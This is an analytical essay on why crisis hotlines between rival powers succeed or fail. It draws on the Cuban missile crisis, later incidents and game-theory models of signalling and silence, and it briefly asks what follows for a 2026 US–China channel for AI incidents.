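# Hotlines in great-power crises: availability, willingness to use them, and what follows for AI incidents

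## What is a crisis channel, and what could stop it from working?

A crisis channel is any means two governments have arranged for exchanging messages during a crisis. It can be a leaders' hotline with its own cables and code machines, or just the name and number of an officer whose job is to answer. Rival powers have built such channels since the early 1960s, mostly because they feared inadvertent escalation, in which error or misreading makes a crisis more violent although neither side intended it. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through malfunction, loss of control or misuse. The problems that have limited older channels help indicate how much to expect of this one.

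Leaders in a crisis may have no fast way to talk, or one side may refuse to use the channel they have. In October 1962, with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and war looking possible, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy to look for a way out (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). They had no fast line, and the text took about eleven and a half hours to get from the US embassy in Moscow to the White House. In February 2023, just after US jets shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The two ministries had had a telephone link for fifteen years, but CNN (2023) reported that China declined the call.

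The people who built the first hotline were responding to the lack of a direct line in 1962. Kennedy (1963) justified it by saying that an "age of fast-moving events requires quick, dependable communications". That diagnosis is still common. Murphy (2026), in *Lost Signals*, starts from the missing line of 1962 and asks whether leaders can still trust the lines that governments built in response. But if the balloon call is the more typical case, a better line would change little.

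### Who is at each end

A hotline is a dedicated, standing crisis channel between two governments or militaries. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) between the United States and the Soviet Union set up the original, the Direct Communications Link, and specified teleprinters rather than the red telephone people tend to picture. A wire circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as the fallback. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each side promised to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own head of government, but the link runs between terminals, so somebody at the receiving end has to read each message, translate it and find the leader.

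A defence line connects ministries or military commands. Patterson (2008), in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reports that the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry formally agreed on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008, after years of talks. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) describes the first call that April, in which the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, briefly congratulated his counterpart on a promotion. Other military lines connect much lower levels of command. During the Syrian war, a line between the US and Russian centres that directed air operations there allowed officers to keep aircraft apart, though not to settle political disputes. Press reports cited by Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines*, put its use at up to ten or twelve times a day.

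Military channels also need upkeep, and officials well below the ministers do that work. A US and Chinese working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the US sent the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and China sent a senior colonel who is deputy director of a regional bureau. The two sides discussed adding channels. This was the group's fourth meeting, according to the Chinese defence ministry's account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

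A risk reduction centre is an office with a permanent staff. The negotiation expert William Ury proposed a joint US–Soviet crisis centre in 1985. In 1987 the two governments instead created a pair of centres, one in each capital, whose staffs work around the clock and pass each other the notifications that arms control agreements require. Miller describes this as building an institution at the working level, whereas the hotline was for heads of state. The American centre still exists inside the State Department. Extending the idea has proved harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that a US proposal for nuclear crisis communication among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had not won consensus as of May 2026.

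Embassies are the oldest channel and need no special equipment. Messages pass between the ambassador and the host country's foreign ministry. Khrushchev sent his letter this way, starting with a messenger who carried it to the US embassy.

A back channel is an unofficial or secret route, such as a trusted ambassador or go-between. Late in the 1962 crisis, President Kennedy's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, spoke privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy said the president saw Khrushchev's letter of 26 October as a suitable basis for a settlement. Dobrynin reported the talk to Moscow in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, including a warning that the situation might get out of control. This route shows that a back channel can be very frank and still be slow, since messages between the two leaders had to pass through two other men and a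 cable.

Track 2 talks are between experts and former officials who do not formally speak for their governments. Participants can explain how officials in their own capital are likely to think but cannot commit their government to anything, so Track 2 is poorly suited to the night of a crisis. It is more useful years earlier, for working out how each side would interpret a call.

### Four things that have to go right

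A message sent through any channel has to meet four conditions. Availability means the message can physically reach the other side in time, securely and intact. Willingness means one side chooses to send it and the other chooses to accept it, so either government can prevent the exchange. Capacity to answer means someone with the authority and the facts to reply can do so before leaders decide what to do. Credibility means the receiver believes the message enough to act on it.

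Analysts often use a coarser division. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* separates technical interference with crisis channels, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, from diplomatic misuse, such as refusing to respond or using the line for coercion. The finer division seems useful because technical problems can need different fixes. A cyberattack that cuts the line damages availability, while a deepfake that imitates a president damages credibility. The coarser division also has no obvious place for an official who answers in good faith but does not yet know what their own side has done.

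Even a message proven to be genuine may not be credible, because the sender could be lying. Miller quotes a 2014 Chatham House report on near-uses of nuclear weapons, which argued that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to have an interest in resolving the crisis. That trust is hard for two governments to maintain during a crisis.

The chance that communication succeeds is then the product of four conditional probabilities:

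P(success) = P(available) × P(willing, given available) × P(able to answer, given both) × P(believed, given all three)

"Success" here means only that a message gets through, the other side takes it and can answer it, and the receiver believes it. It does not mean that the crisis calms down. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, then US national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow, as he later wrote, "to keep up the pressure". In this formula, even a threat counts as a success if it meets all four conditions.

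The binding constraint is the factor whose improvement would do most to make communication succeed, given the state of the others. In the formula, raising a factor *f* by a small amount *d* raises the product by *d* times the product divided by *f*, so for steps of equal size, improving the lowest factor raises the product most. The two crises below illustrate this with invented numbers.

| | Slow line | Refused call |
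|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Willingness | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Capacity to answer | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Credibility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Chance of success** | **0.205** | **0.086** |
| after adding 0.05 to availability | 0.231 | 0.090 |
| after adding 0.05 to willingness | 0.216 | 0.100 |
| after adding 0.05 to capacity to answer | 0.217 | 0.094 |
| after adding 0.05 to credibility | 0.222 | 0.093 |

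With the slow line, availability is the main constraint, and a perfect line would raise the chance of success from 0.205 to 0.513. With the refused call, the main constraint is willingness. A perfect line would raise the chance of success only to 0.090, while complete willingness would raise it to 0.285. The constraint can differ between crises, even when the same two governments are involved, so a claim that "the problem is willingness" or "the problem is equipment" needs to be limited to specified crises.

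The definition compares equal increases in probability, which are not equally easy to achieve. A government can raise availability by a few percentage points by adding a satellite circuit, but it may have no way to raise the other side's willingness by the same amount. The result also depends on measuring increases in percentage points. If any one factor instead rose by a tenth of its own value, the product would also rise by a tenth, so no factor would bind more than another.

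### Where the model breaks down

Multiplying the four conditional probabilities is valid whether or not the factors are independent. But changing one factor can also change another, since the design of a line can affect how willing people are to use it.

Reserving a line for emergencies keeps it clear, but can also discourage leaders from using it. In December 1962 the United States proposed that the new link should, as a general matter, be "reserved for emergency use", for instance in a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. Using such a line signals an emergency to the other side and to one's own staff, so a leader who hopes to keep an incident small may hold back. Lines between militaries avoid some of this problem because officers can deal with a mishap without involving anyone senior. The risk reduction centres avoid more of it because their staffs exchange messages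 routinely, so one more message need not alarm anybody.

But when both sides use a line every day, either government can make a show of cutting it off, and will tend to do so when relations are bad. Miller points out that North and South Korea use their hotline for daily communication, except when it is interrupted in periods of tension.

Better availability can even reduce capacity to answer. A leaders' hotline bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the military uninformed for a while. In a study of the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, which Miller cites, Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon found that top decision-makers, replying faster over the hotline, took no account of a key meeting between diplomats because ordinary diplomacy could not keep pace.

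Willingness also affects availability. The idea of a US–Soviet hotline came up as early as 1958, but nothing came of it then. After the Cuban crisis, Moscow accepted the idea in April 1963, the two sides signed in June, and the link was running by 30 August. It used teleprinters, which were already old technology, so the change was political. In March 1971 a White House staff memorandum recommended offering Beijing a hotline and predicted that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal", but it took nearly three decades to get a leaders' line between Washington and Beijing. Its absence in a crisis during those decades may have been a product of unwillingness, even though it could be classed as a failure of availability.

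### What evidence could tell the factors apart

The most useful cases are those in which communication failed even though either availability or willingness was clearly in place. When leaders had a working line but nobody used it, the failure suggests a lack of willingness, and when they were trying hard to talk but had no line, it suggests a lack of availability. Both kinds of case exist, but the real examples are less clear-cut than these descriptions.

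The Moscow–Washington hotline was working but went unused during the weeks of rising tension before the June 1967 war. Simon and Simon take this as a sign that Moscow had no interest in easing the tension. They may be right, but the line was meant for emergencies, the embassies were open, and either government could have thought that ordinary diplomacy was still enough. An unused line shows unwillingness only if there was a reason to use it at the time.

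The evidence for willingness in 1962 is better, because both leaders kept improvising ways to reach each other, which shows that they wanted to talk. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) answered a message that Khrushchev had broadcast by radio, without waiting for the official text. Improvising also got the messages through eventually, so availability was poor but not zero. Nobody can say how much danger the delays added.

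Silence is even harder to interpret. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry and military left the US ambassador's inquiries unanswered for several hours, according to Jamestown Foundation's *U.S.-China Military Hotline a Model for Cross-Strait CBM*. Officials in Beijing may have refused to reply, but they could just as well have had no facts to give, or nobody with the authority to give them. These would all have looked the same to the embassy. The balloon call is much clearer evidence that China was unwilling to talk, because its defence ministry said publicly that it had chosen not to take the call, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. That rules out a broken line or a lost request, but it doesn't establish why the ministry refused, since a government's public reason may not be its real one.

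So the cases can sometimes rule out a factor for a particular crisis, but they cannot supply numbers like those in the table. Serious crises between nuclear powers are few, and each has a single outcome that many combinations of four probabilities would fit equally well.

Secrecy makes the sample worse. Walker and Facini (2022), in *Atlas of Crisis Communications*, mapped the lines between nuclear-armed states from public information only. In several cases they could not establish whether a line was working or had ever existed, including a terrorism hotline that India and Pakistan agreed on after the 2008 Mumbai attack. Published dates differ even for the US–China leaders' line, which Walker and Facini date to 1997 and Miller to April 1998. The public record also probably misses more successful calls than refusals. When a minister refuses a call, the other side may put out a statement, as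 the Pentagon did in 2023, but a misunderstanding that two officers clear up in ten minutes may leave no public trace. This would make unwillingness look more common than it is, although governments also have reasons to publicise when their hotline worked.

Even with more records, researchers could not know how a crisis would have gone without a hotline. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the 1967 war, all now declassified, and the superpowers stayed out of the war. But by 10 June, when Soviet warnings were at their sharpest, Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the war might have ended that day even without the hotline.

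## Why would a leader refuse a call or disbelieve a message?

A true message can fail to persuade even when the channel works. The political scientist James Fearon shows this in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) with an example from July 1914, when the governments of Europe could reach each other within hours by telegraph and through their ambassadors. As Austria-Hungary prepared to move against Serbia, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that St Petersburg could not accept threats or military action against the Serbs. The warning was true, but it changed few minds in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

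### Why talk may tell a rival nothing

War destroys lives and wealth, so for almost any war there is some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Rational governments could find it if each knew how strong the other was and how much the other cared about the issue. But each government knows these things only about itself, and it can gain by exaggerating them.

This example follows Fearon's model, with invented numbers. Government A can seize part of a territory worth 1, and government B can accept the loss or fight. If they fight, A has a 50% chance of winning the whole territory. Fighting would cost A 0.1, and it would cost B 0.1 if B is resolute or 0.3 if B dreads war. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B dreads war.

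If B is resolute, it expects 0.4 from fighting and will let A take up to 0.6. If B dreads war, it expects only 0.2 and will let A take up to 0.8. A can take 0.6 without risking war. Taking 0.8 gives A an average of 0.64, because B gives way 60% of the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.4 to A. So A takes 0.8 and runs a 40% risk of war.

Now suppose B has a hotline and can announce that it will fight if A takes more than 0.6. B will say this if it is resolute, because it is true, but also if it dreads war, because B would keep 0.4 of the territory instead of 0.2 if A believed it. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and still takes 0.8. Fearon proves more generally that if B loses nothing by making the announcement, and A does not pick its demand at random, A demands the same whatever B says and the risk of war does not change.

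The proof assumes that both kinds of B want A to believe the same thing. It also assumes that the two governments deal with each other once, that each acts as a single rational person, and that the announcement itself affects nobody's payoff. Governments can get around the last assumption by sending signals that expose them to some loss. They can mobilise troops, sign an alliance or stake the leader's standing at home, which a government that dreads war may be unwilling to do. But mobilising troops is informative partly because it creates a real risk of war, so it can increase the danger that leaders hoped to reduce. A telephone call exposes the caller to almost no loss, so in this situation it gives the other leader little reason to believe the message.

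The same incentives can keep a leader from calling at all. German leaders could have asked London directly whether Britain would fight, but the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, avoided pointed questions because they might have revealed how strongly Germany backed Austria and made Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become harder.

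A rising power may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength in ten years' time, but nobody can enforce that promise. Fearon treats this as a separate cause of war, and a better hotline would not help.

### When private words do carry information

Governments usually deal with each other more than once. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, models diplomacy as costless talk in an endlessly repeated game, where similar states face different situations over time. A government may then admit that it won't fight over something minor, so that others will believe it later on an issue it cares about more. If others catch it bluffing, it communicates less effectively for a while and is less likely to get what it wants.

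In a stripped-down version, a bluff tempts a government when its immediate gain exceeds the chance of exposure times the value of being believable later. Suppose the gain is 3 and the chance of exposure is 50%. If future credibility is worth 10, the expected loss is 5 and honesty pays. If it is worth only 4, the expected loss is 2 and bluffing pays. So the result needs rivals who notice bluffs and remember them, and a leader who cares about later disputes. A leader who thinks the present crisis will decide everything has little reason to protect a reputation. (For the full mathematics, Sartori, in *Research & Publications*, sends readers to the appendix of a later book, because the article has typos.)

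Some evidence suggests that governments pay attention to each other's records. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) finds a close statistical link between a state's past actions and whether others later start disputes with it. However, a reputation for standing firm is different from one for telling the truth.

The Korean War is a harder case to interpret. In October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, which divided Korea. Washington did not believe the warning, and Chinese troops entered the war that month. Sartori attributes the disbelief to China's recent threats over Taiwan, which it had not carried out. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, points to American officials' distrust of the go-between. A direct line might have solved the problem of the go-between, but it could not have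 removed any doubts left by the earlier threats.

Secrecy can also make a message more effective. Leaders often threaten in public because the embarrassment of backing down in front of their own voters makes the threat more believable. But in the model in *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007), the leader receiving the threat also has a domestic audience, so publicity makes it harder for that leader to give way too. Suppose the receiver would lose 20 by conceding, 50 in a war, and another 20 at home if the concession were public. If a public threat is certainly genuine, the receiver concedes, because losing 40 is better than losing 50. If a private threat has only a 50% chance of being genuine, the receiver still concedes, because losing 20 is better than an expected loss of 25.

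Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the Alaska boundary dispute, which the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, settled in 1903. The argument holds only if both sides keep the secret. A private line loses most of its advantage if the receiver expects the caller's press office to publish an account the next morning.

A government can also show its resolve by how much it demands. Trager points out in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that a large demand may win more but puts a smaller concession at risk. Suppose a government values a compromise at 4 and total victory at 10, and its rival would grant the compromise 80% of the time and total victory 30% of the time. If refused, the government must fight or retreat, which is worth 3 if it is resolute and −5 if it dreads war. A resolute government expects 3.8 from asking for the compromise and 5.1 from demanding total victory.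 A government that dreads war expects 2.2 and −0.5, so it asks for the compromise.

The large demand can be informative because making it lowers the chance of getting something without a fight, even though the message itself is easy to send. This works only if the compromise is worth something to a government that prefers it to war, and if the rival sometimes refuses the large demand even when it believes the sender is serious. If the rival always gave in to a credible large demand, every government would make one. Trager argues in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that talk alone can also be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Rivals may therefore be able to speak quite openly about finding a missing pilot and still learn nothing from each other about a disputed island.

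Private talk does seem to have mattered in at least one long crisis. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. They compared Soviet actions, public statements and private statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced those assessments most, as Fearon would expect. But private statements influenced them more than public ones, which were noisier, and this is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Fearon's model. The finding comes from a single crisis and concerns what the White House believed, which may not have been correct.

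The rank of the people talking may matter too. Eric Min, writing about possible talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, argues that talks that start at a high level are less likely to stay private, and that leaders are then more likely to posture. If so, staff officers may sometimes convey more over a direct line than presidents would in a call.

### When both sides gain from answering

In some crises, each side fears that the other is about to attack, even though neither is demanding anything. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even if both sides were rational. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because the other might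 shoot first.

In Schelling's example each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets *h* = 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. There is also a probability *P* that the other side attacks when it should hold back, perhaps through a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. Then:

- Holding back is worth (1 − P) × 1 − P × h.
- Attacking is worth (1 − P) × h.

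Holding back is better whenever P, the chance that the other side will attack, is less than 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of surprise. With *h* at 0.5, both sides can tolerate almost a 50% chance of attack. If *h* were 0.9, they could tolerate less than 10%.

Schelling found, contrary to his expectation, that fear doesn't multiply here as long as both players calculate and both know *P*. Either the danger is already large enough to make one of them attack, or neither attacks. Fear does multiply when people act from nervousness, and it can when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A government that fears attack may tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other government more to fear.

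Below the limit, Schelling notes, the two sides could agree not to shoot if they could communicate and check that they understood each other, and neither would have a reason to cheat. Leaders who believe they are in this position should want to take the call, even from an enemy. Above the limit, they would need a binding agreement, which a phone call cannot provide.

A leader may disbelieve a calming message because a government secretly planning an attack would send one too. Schelling traced the hotline idea back to the Greek soldier and historian Xenophon, in a passage that Isegoria's *Don't speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reprints. A Greek army was leaving Persia with a Persian army as escort, and each suspected the other. The Greek commander asked for a meeting "to put a stop to these suspicions before they ended in open hostility". The Persian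 commander was friendly, then invited the Greek generals to his tent, where his men seized them, and they were soon dead.

Schelling's no-shooting agreement assumes that both sides already know *P*. A call can therefore show whether the other side understands the situation, but words alone can't rule out a hidden plan to attack. The caller can help by offering something the other side can check, such as aircraft returning to base. Schelling suggests that a rich government might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since it too suffers if the enemy acts on a false alarm.

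Third parties can make reassurance harder. Baliga and Sjöström find in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that when aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other, a hawkish extremist can use a public message to push both sides towards conflict. A private line at least gives the two governments a way to contradict the message before acting on it.

### What silence can gain

After many incidents, nobody expects an attack. The ships have separated or the plane is down, and the two governments are arguing over who was at fault and who should apologise. The government receiving the call may then do better by not answering. By staying silent, it can signal that it won't settle for minor concessions, gain time to agree on a position, or get the caller to offer more to resume contact.

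Suppose the receiver's silence has probability *s* of winning a concession worth *G*, and probability *r* of allowing another clash in which each side loses *L*. If answering at once would simply end the matter, the receiver does better by staying silent when *sG* exceeds *rL*. In the table, *s* is 50%, *G* is 4 and *L* is 20, and the caller loses as much from the concession as the receiver gains. Each cell gives the caller's payoff first, then the receiver's.

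| Situation | Receiver answers | Receiver stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Both fear a surprise attack | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Dispute over blame, 5% risk of another clash | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| Dispute over blame, 15% risk of another clash | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |

The surprise-attack row uses Schelling's payoffs and assumes that silence leads both sides to attack. The other numbers are invented, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the dispute over blame, the receiver gains from silence until the risk of another clash reaches 10%. The caller wants an answer in every row, so it may treat a refusal as irrational even when the receiver benefits from it. The two governments may also disagree about which row describes their situation, with one worried about a second collision and the other waiting for an apology.

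By the logic of Fearon's costly signals, refusing a call signals resolve only if it creates a danger that a less determined government would avoid. But refusing is most useful when there is little danger, and then even a less determined government can do it. A refusal that works well for extracting an apology may therefore be very weak evidence of willingness to fight.

Silence can also conceal preparations. Slantchev shows that a strong government may pretend to be weak to keep the advantage of surprise, so a rival should not take the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. Silence is therefore dangerous when the caller already fears an attack, whatever the receiver means by it.

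### Can a hotline encourage more risk?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something protects against the consequences. Suppose a government flies 100 close patrols a year near a rival's coast, each with a 4% chance of a clash, so it should expect 4 clashes a year. If a hotline halves the chance to 2%, the expected number falls to 2. But if the government responds by flying 200 patrols, it should expect 4 clashes again, and with more than 200 it should expect more than it did without the hotline. In general, if a hotline cuts the risk per patrol by a fraction *e*, the break-even number of patrols is the original number divided by (1 − *e*).

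Whether patrols would double depends on what was limiting them. If the air force has no spare aircraft, the number of patrols stays the same and the hotline keeps its full benefit. If fear of a clash was the limit, the government will add patrols until the value of one more equals its expected harm. Suppose a clash does 100 units of harm, the hotline cuts the chance of a clash on each patrol from 4% to 2%, and the value of the *n*th patrol is 8 − 0.04*n*. The government then goes from 100 patrols to 150. Expected clashes fall from 4 to 3, when they would have fallen to 2 had patrols stayed at 100, so the hotline keeps half of its benefit.

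A hotline can also keep a clash from spreading, which a count of clashes doesn't show. Suppose 10% of clashes used to lead to wider fighting and the hotline cuts this to 5%. The original 100 patrols would lead to wider fighting 0.4 times a year on average. With the hotline, 200 patrols would lead to it 0.2 times a year, and it would take 400 to bring the average back to 0.4. So a hotline would make things worse only if patrols increased greatly or if it did little once a clash had begun.

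The coastal government may object anyway, because it would still face the extra patrols even if fewer of them end badly. It may also see the danger as useful. Schelling describes a "threat that leaves something to chance", which works because a confrontation could get out of hand even if nobody wants it to. A hotline that makes confrontations safer weakens that threat. A government could therefore refuse to answer, or refuse to install a line at all, to keep patrols risky for the other side. Chinese officials have made a version of this argument. The risk has to be real for the threat to work, so the government that refuses is also exposed to it.

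### When should leaders use a working line?

The theories lead to different expectations about who will answer and what the other side will believe.

| Theory | What should happen when a line works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon: reasons to mislead | Claims about willingness to fight change little without costly action | A costless claim leads the rival to reduce its demands |
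| Sartori: reputation for honesty | Messages persuade until the receiver catches the sender bluffing | Belief stays the same after an exposed bluff |
| Kurizaki: secrecy | Leaders concede in private if they expect the other side to keep quiet | Leaders concede just as readily in public |
| Trager: the cost of a demand | A large demand persuades when it puts a likely compromise at risk | Large and small demands persuade equally well |
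| Schelling: fear of surprise attack | Both sides answer quickly while each fears the other will strike | A side that fears attack and wants peace ignores the call |
| Payoff of silence | The aggrieved side waits while another clash is unlikely, then answers after a concession or when danger rises | It answers at once although waiting would cost it little |
| Moral hazard | The side making the patrols wants a line and increases patrols once it has one, while the other side resists | Patrols do not increase after the line opens |

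Several of these reasons could apply in the same crisis. A government might answer within minutes while it fears an attack, then refuse calls for a week once the dispute is about who was to blame. Comparing stages of a single crisis is useful because the equipment and the governments stay the same while the reasons for talking change.

Timing can also help show whether a government is refusing to answer or can't answer yet. A government that doesn't yet know what its own pilots did is likely to start talking when their reports come in. If it has the reports and still refuses to talk until the other side apologises, it was probably holding out for the apology.

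## When has slow or fragile equipment been the problem?

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that poor equipment can be dangerous. Both leaders wanted to talk, and the documents record when many of their messages left and arrived, so researchers can examine what the delays did without wondering whether either leader was unwilling to communicate.

### How messages travelled in October 1962

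A messenger brought Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated it into English, and their telegram, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m. (noon in Washington). According to Chang and Kornbluh's (1998) chronology of the crisis, compiled from government documents, the State Department received it in four sections between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. The White House had it at 9:15 p.m.

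The embassy spent up to two and a quarter hours translating and preparing the letter. The first section arrived about six hours later, and the rest took another three. The documents don't show how much of those six hours went to encrypting, waiting for a circuit, transmitting and decoding. The whole journey took closer to eleven and a half hours than the twelve given in many accounts. Twelve is roughly what an eight-hour time difference would give, but Washington was still on summer time that Friday, seven hours behind Moscow.

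Some of the delay happened in Washington. An earlier letter from Khrushchev reached the State Department at 9:24 p.m. on 24 October, but nearly an hour and a half passed before someone read it to Kennedy.

The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded cables through Western Union, the commercial telegraph company, whose messenger collected them. Embassy officials later recalled that they could only pray he would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl.

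Radio was much faster. On 27 October, Radio Moscow broadcast a new message from Khrushchev, offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Chang and Kornbluh say the broadcast began at 9 a.m. Washington time, but they also cite a report that the written copy reached the US embassy during the broadcast, at 5 p.m. in Moscow. That was 10 a.m. in Washington, so the 9 a.m. start may be wrong. The White House had the full text from a monitoring service by 11:03 a.m. For the message of 28 October, the Soviet news agency TASS transmitted an English version, so Washington did not have to translate it. That version survives as *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*.

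Kennedy used publicity in the same way. His staff also handed the text of his reply to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press, according to the heading of *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962). Chang and Kornbluh explain this as a way to avoid delay. The next day the White House published Kennedy's answer 28 minutes before the time on the telegram to Moscow.

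| Message | Route | Sent (Washington time) | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's private letter, 26 October | Telegram from the US embassy | 9:43 a.m. | White House, 9:15 p.m. |
| Khrushchev's offer to trade missiles, 27 October | Radio Moscow | 9 or 10 a.m. | Full text in the White House, 11:03 a.m. |
| Robert Kennedy's private offer, 27 October | Cable from the Soviet embassy | After a meeting that began at 7:45 p.m. | Moscow, on Sunday; hour uncertain |
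| Kennedy's formal reply, 27 October | Telegram, Soviet embassy and press | 8:05 p.m. | Hour uncertain |
| Khrushchev's acceptance, 28 October | Radio Moscow | 9 a.m. | Kennedy's answer was public by 4:35 p.m. |

Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin to deliver the part of the American offer that was too sensitive to broadcast. The National Security Archive has published their conflicting accounts of the meeting. Kennedy wrote in his memoir that he told Dobrynin the missiles in Turkey would soon be gone but could not be part of a bargain. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy said that the president was ready to reach an agreement on them and would need four or five months. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal.

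Ambassador Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had also given him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. This was something like a small hotline, but it only linked the Soviet embassy to the president, a few streets away. Messages between the embassy and Moscow still had to go by cable.

In an interview published by George Washington University, Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky said the Soviet leadership was already meeting on Sunday when a foreign ministry official read him Dobrynin's telegram over the phone. Troyanovsky took notes, went into the room and read them out. Khrushchev later remembered Robert Kennedy as saying that the American military might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's telegram mentions only "unreasonable heads among the generals" who wanted a fight. The message may have changed as it passed from person to person, or Khrushchev may have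 misremembered it years later.

### Did the delays change any decisions?

The usual argument is that slow messages nearly ruined the settlement. Khrushchev's private letter offered terms that Kennedy could accept, but before Kennedy answered, Khrushchev publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Aleksandr Fomin, the KGB's station chief in Washington, had privately floated terms similar to the letter's to John Scali, an American journalist, on 26 October. When Scali demanded an explanation the next afternoon, Fomin blamed "poor communications" and said Khrushchev had drafted the new message before hearing that Washington had reacted well. With a hotline, Kennedy might have accepted the private offer on Friday afternoon.

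Fomin isn't a very reliable witness. Soviet sources later suggested that Moscow hadn't authorised his proposal, although American officials had assumed that it came from the Kremlin and used it to interpret Khrushchev's letter. Troyanovsky gives a different reason for the new demand. The American columnist Walter Lippmann had suggested trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and Khrushchev thought a settlement that included Turkey would look better for the Soviet Union. If so, Khrushchev might have demanded more even if the Americans had quickly accepted his first offer.

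Kennedy also took longer to reply than the letter had taken to arrive. Nearly 23 hours passed between its delivery to the White House and his answer, partly because the broadcast gave his advisers a second offer to argue about. A faster line would have saved perhaps nine hours of transmission but would not have settled that argument.

The accidents of that Saturday are better evidence. In the late morning, a US spy plane from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, apparently carrying nuclear missiles, went to escort it home. By one account, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, shouted that this meant war. Khrushchev could not know whether the plane was lost or scouting targets for an attack. Kennedy explained the flight and expressed regret for it more than a day later, in his answer of 28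 October, after Khrushchev had complained. A fast line could have carried that explanation within minutes, but Kennedy could also have included it in the letter he gave to the press on Saturday evening.

Around noon a Soviet missile shot down another American spy plane, this time over Cuba, and killed the pilot. Local Soviet commanders had made the decision, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack as a deliberate escalation. Troyanovsky recalls that the attack alarmed Khrushchev, who feared another incident like it. Kennedy badly needed to know what Khrushchev knew about who had made the decision, but he might not have believed him. An editor's note to a November cable by Dobrynin (1962) records that the Kennedys had just dropped an earlier go-between, Georgi Bolshakov, whom they blamed for passing on false assurances that no offensive missiles would go to Cuba.

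Both leaders found ways around the slow, private embassy telegrams, but the fast alternative, radio, was public. Through most of Saturday's discussions, Kennedy favoured trading the missiles in Turkey, but his brother told Dobrynin that the greatest difficulty was discussing the trade in public, because NATO allies would see it as a betrayal. Khrushchev had demanded that trade in a radio broadcast. This fits Kurizaki's point that a leader can concede more easily in private. A hotline would have been both quick and private, which seems a stronger argument for it than the twelve-hour delay that people usually cite.

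Even in this crisis, some failures were not technical. On Saturday American officials realised that Soviet captains might not know where the US blockade began, so they sent its location through the United Nations. That evening the UN's acting secretary-general reported that the Soviet representative, Valerian Zorin, had refused the information. Leaders also did not always want events to move faster. Earlier in the week, on the British ambassador's advice, Kennedy had agreed to bring the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Moscow more time to think.

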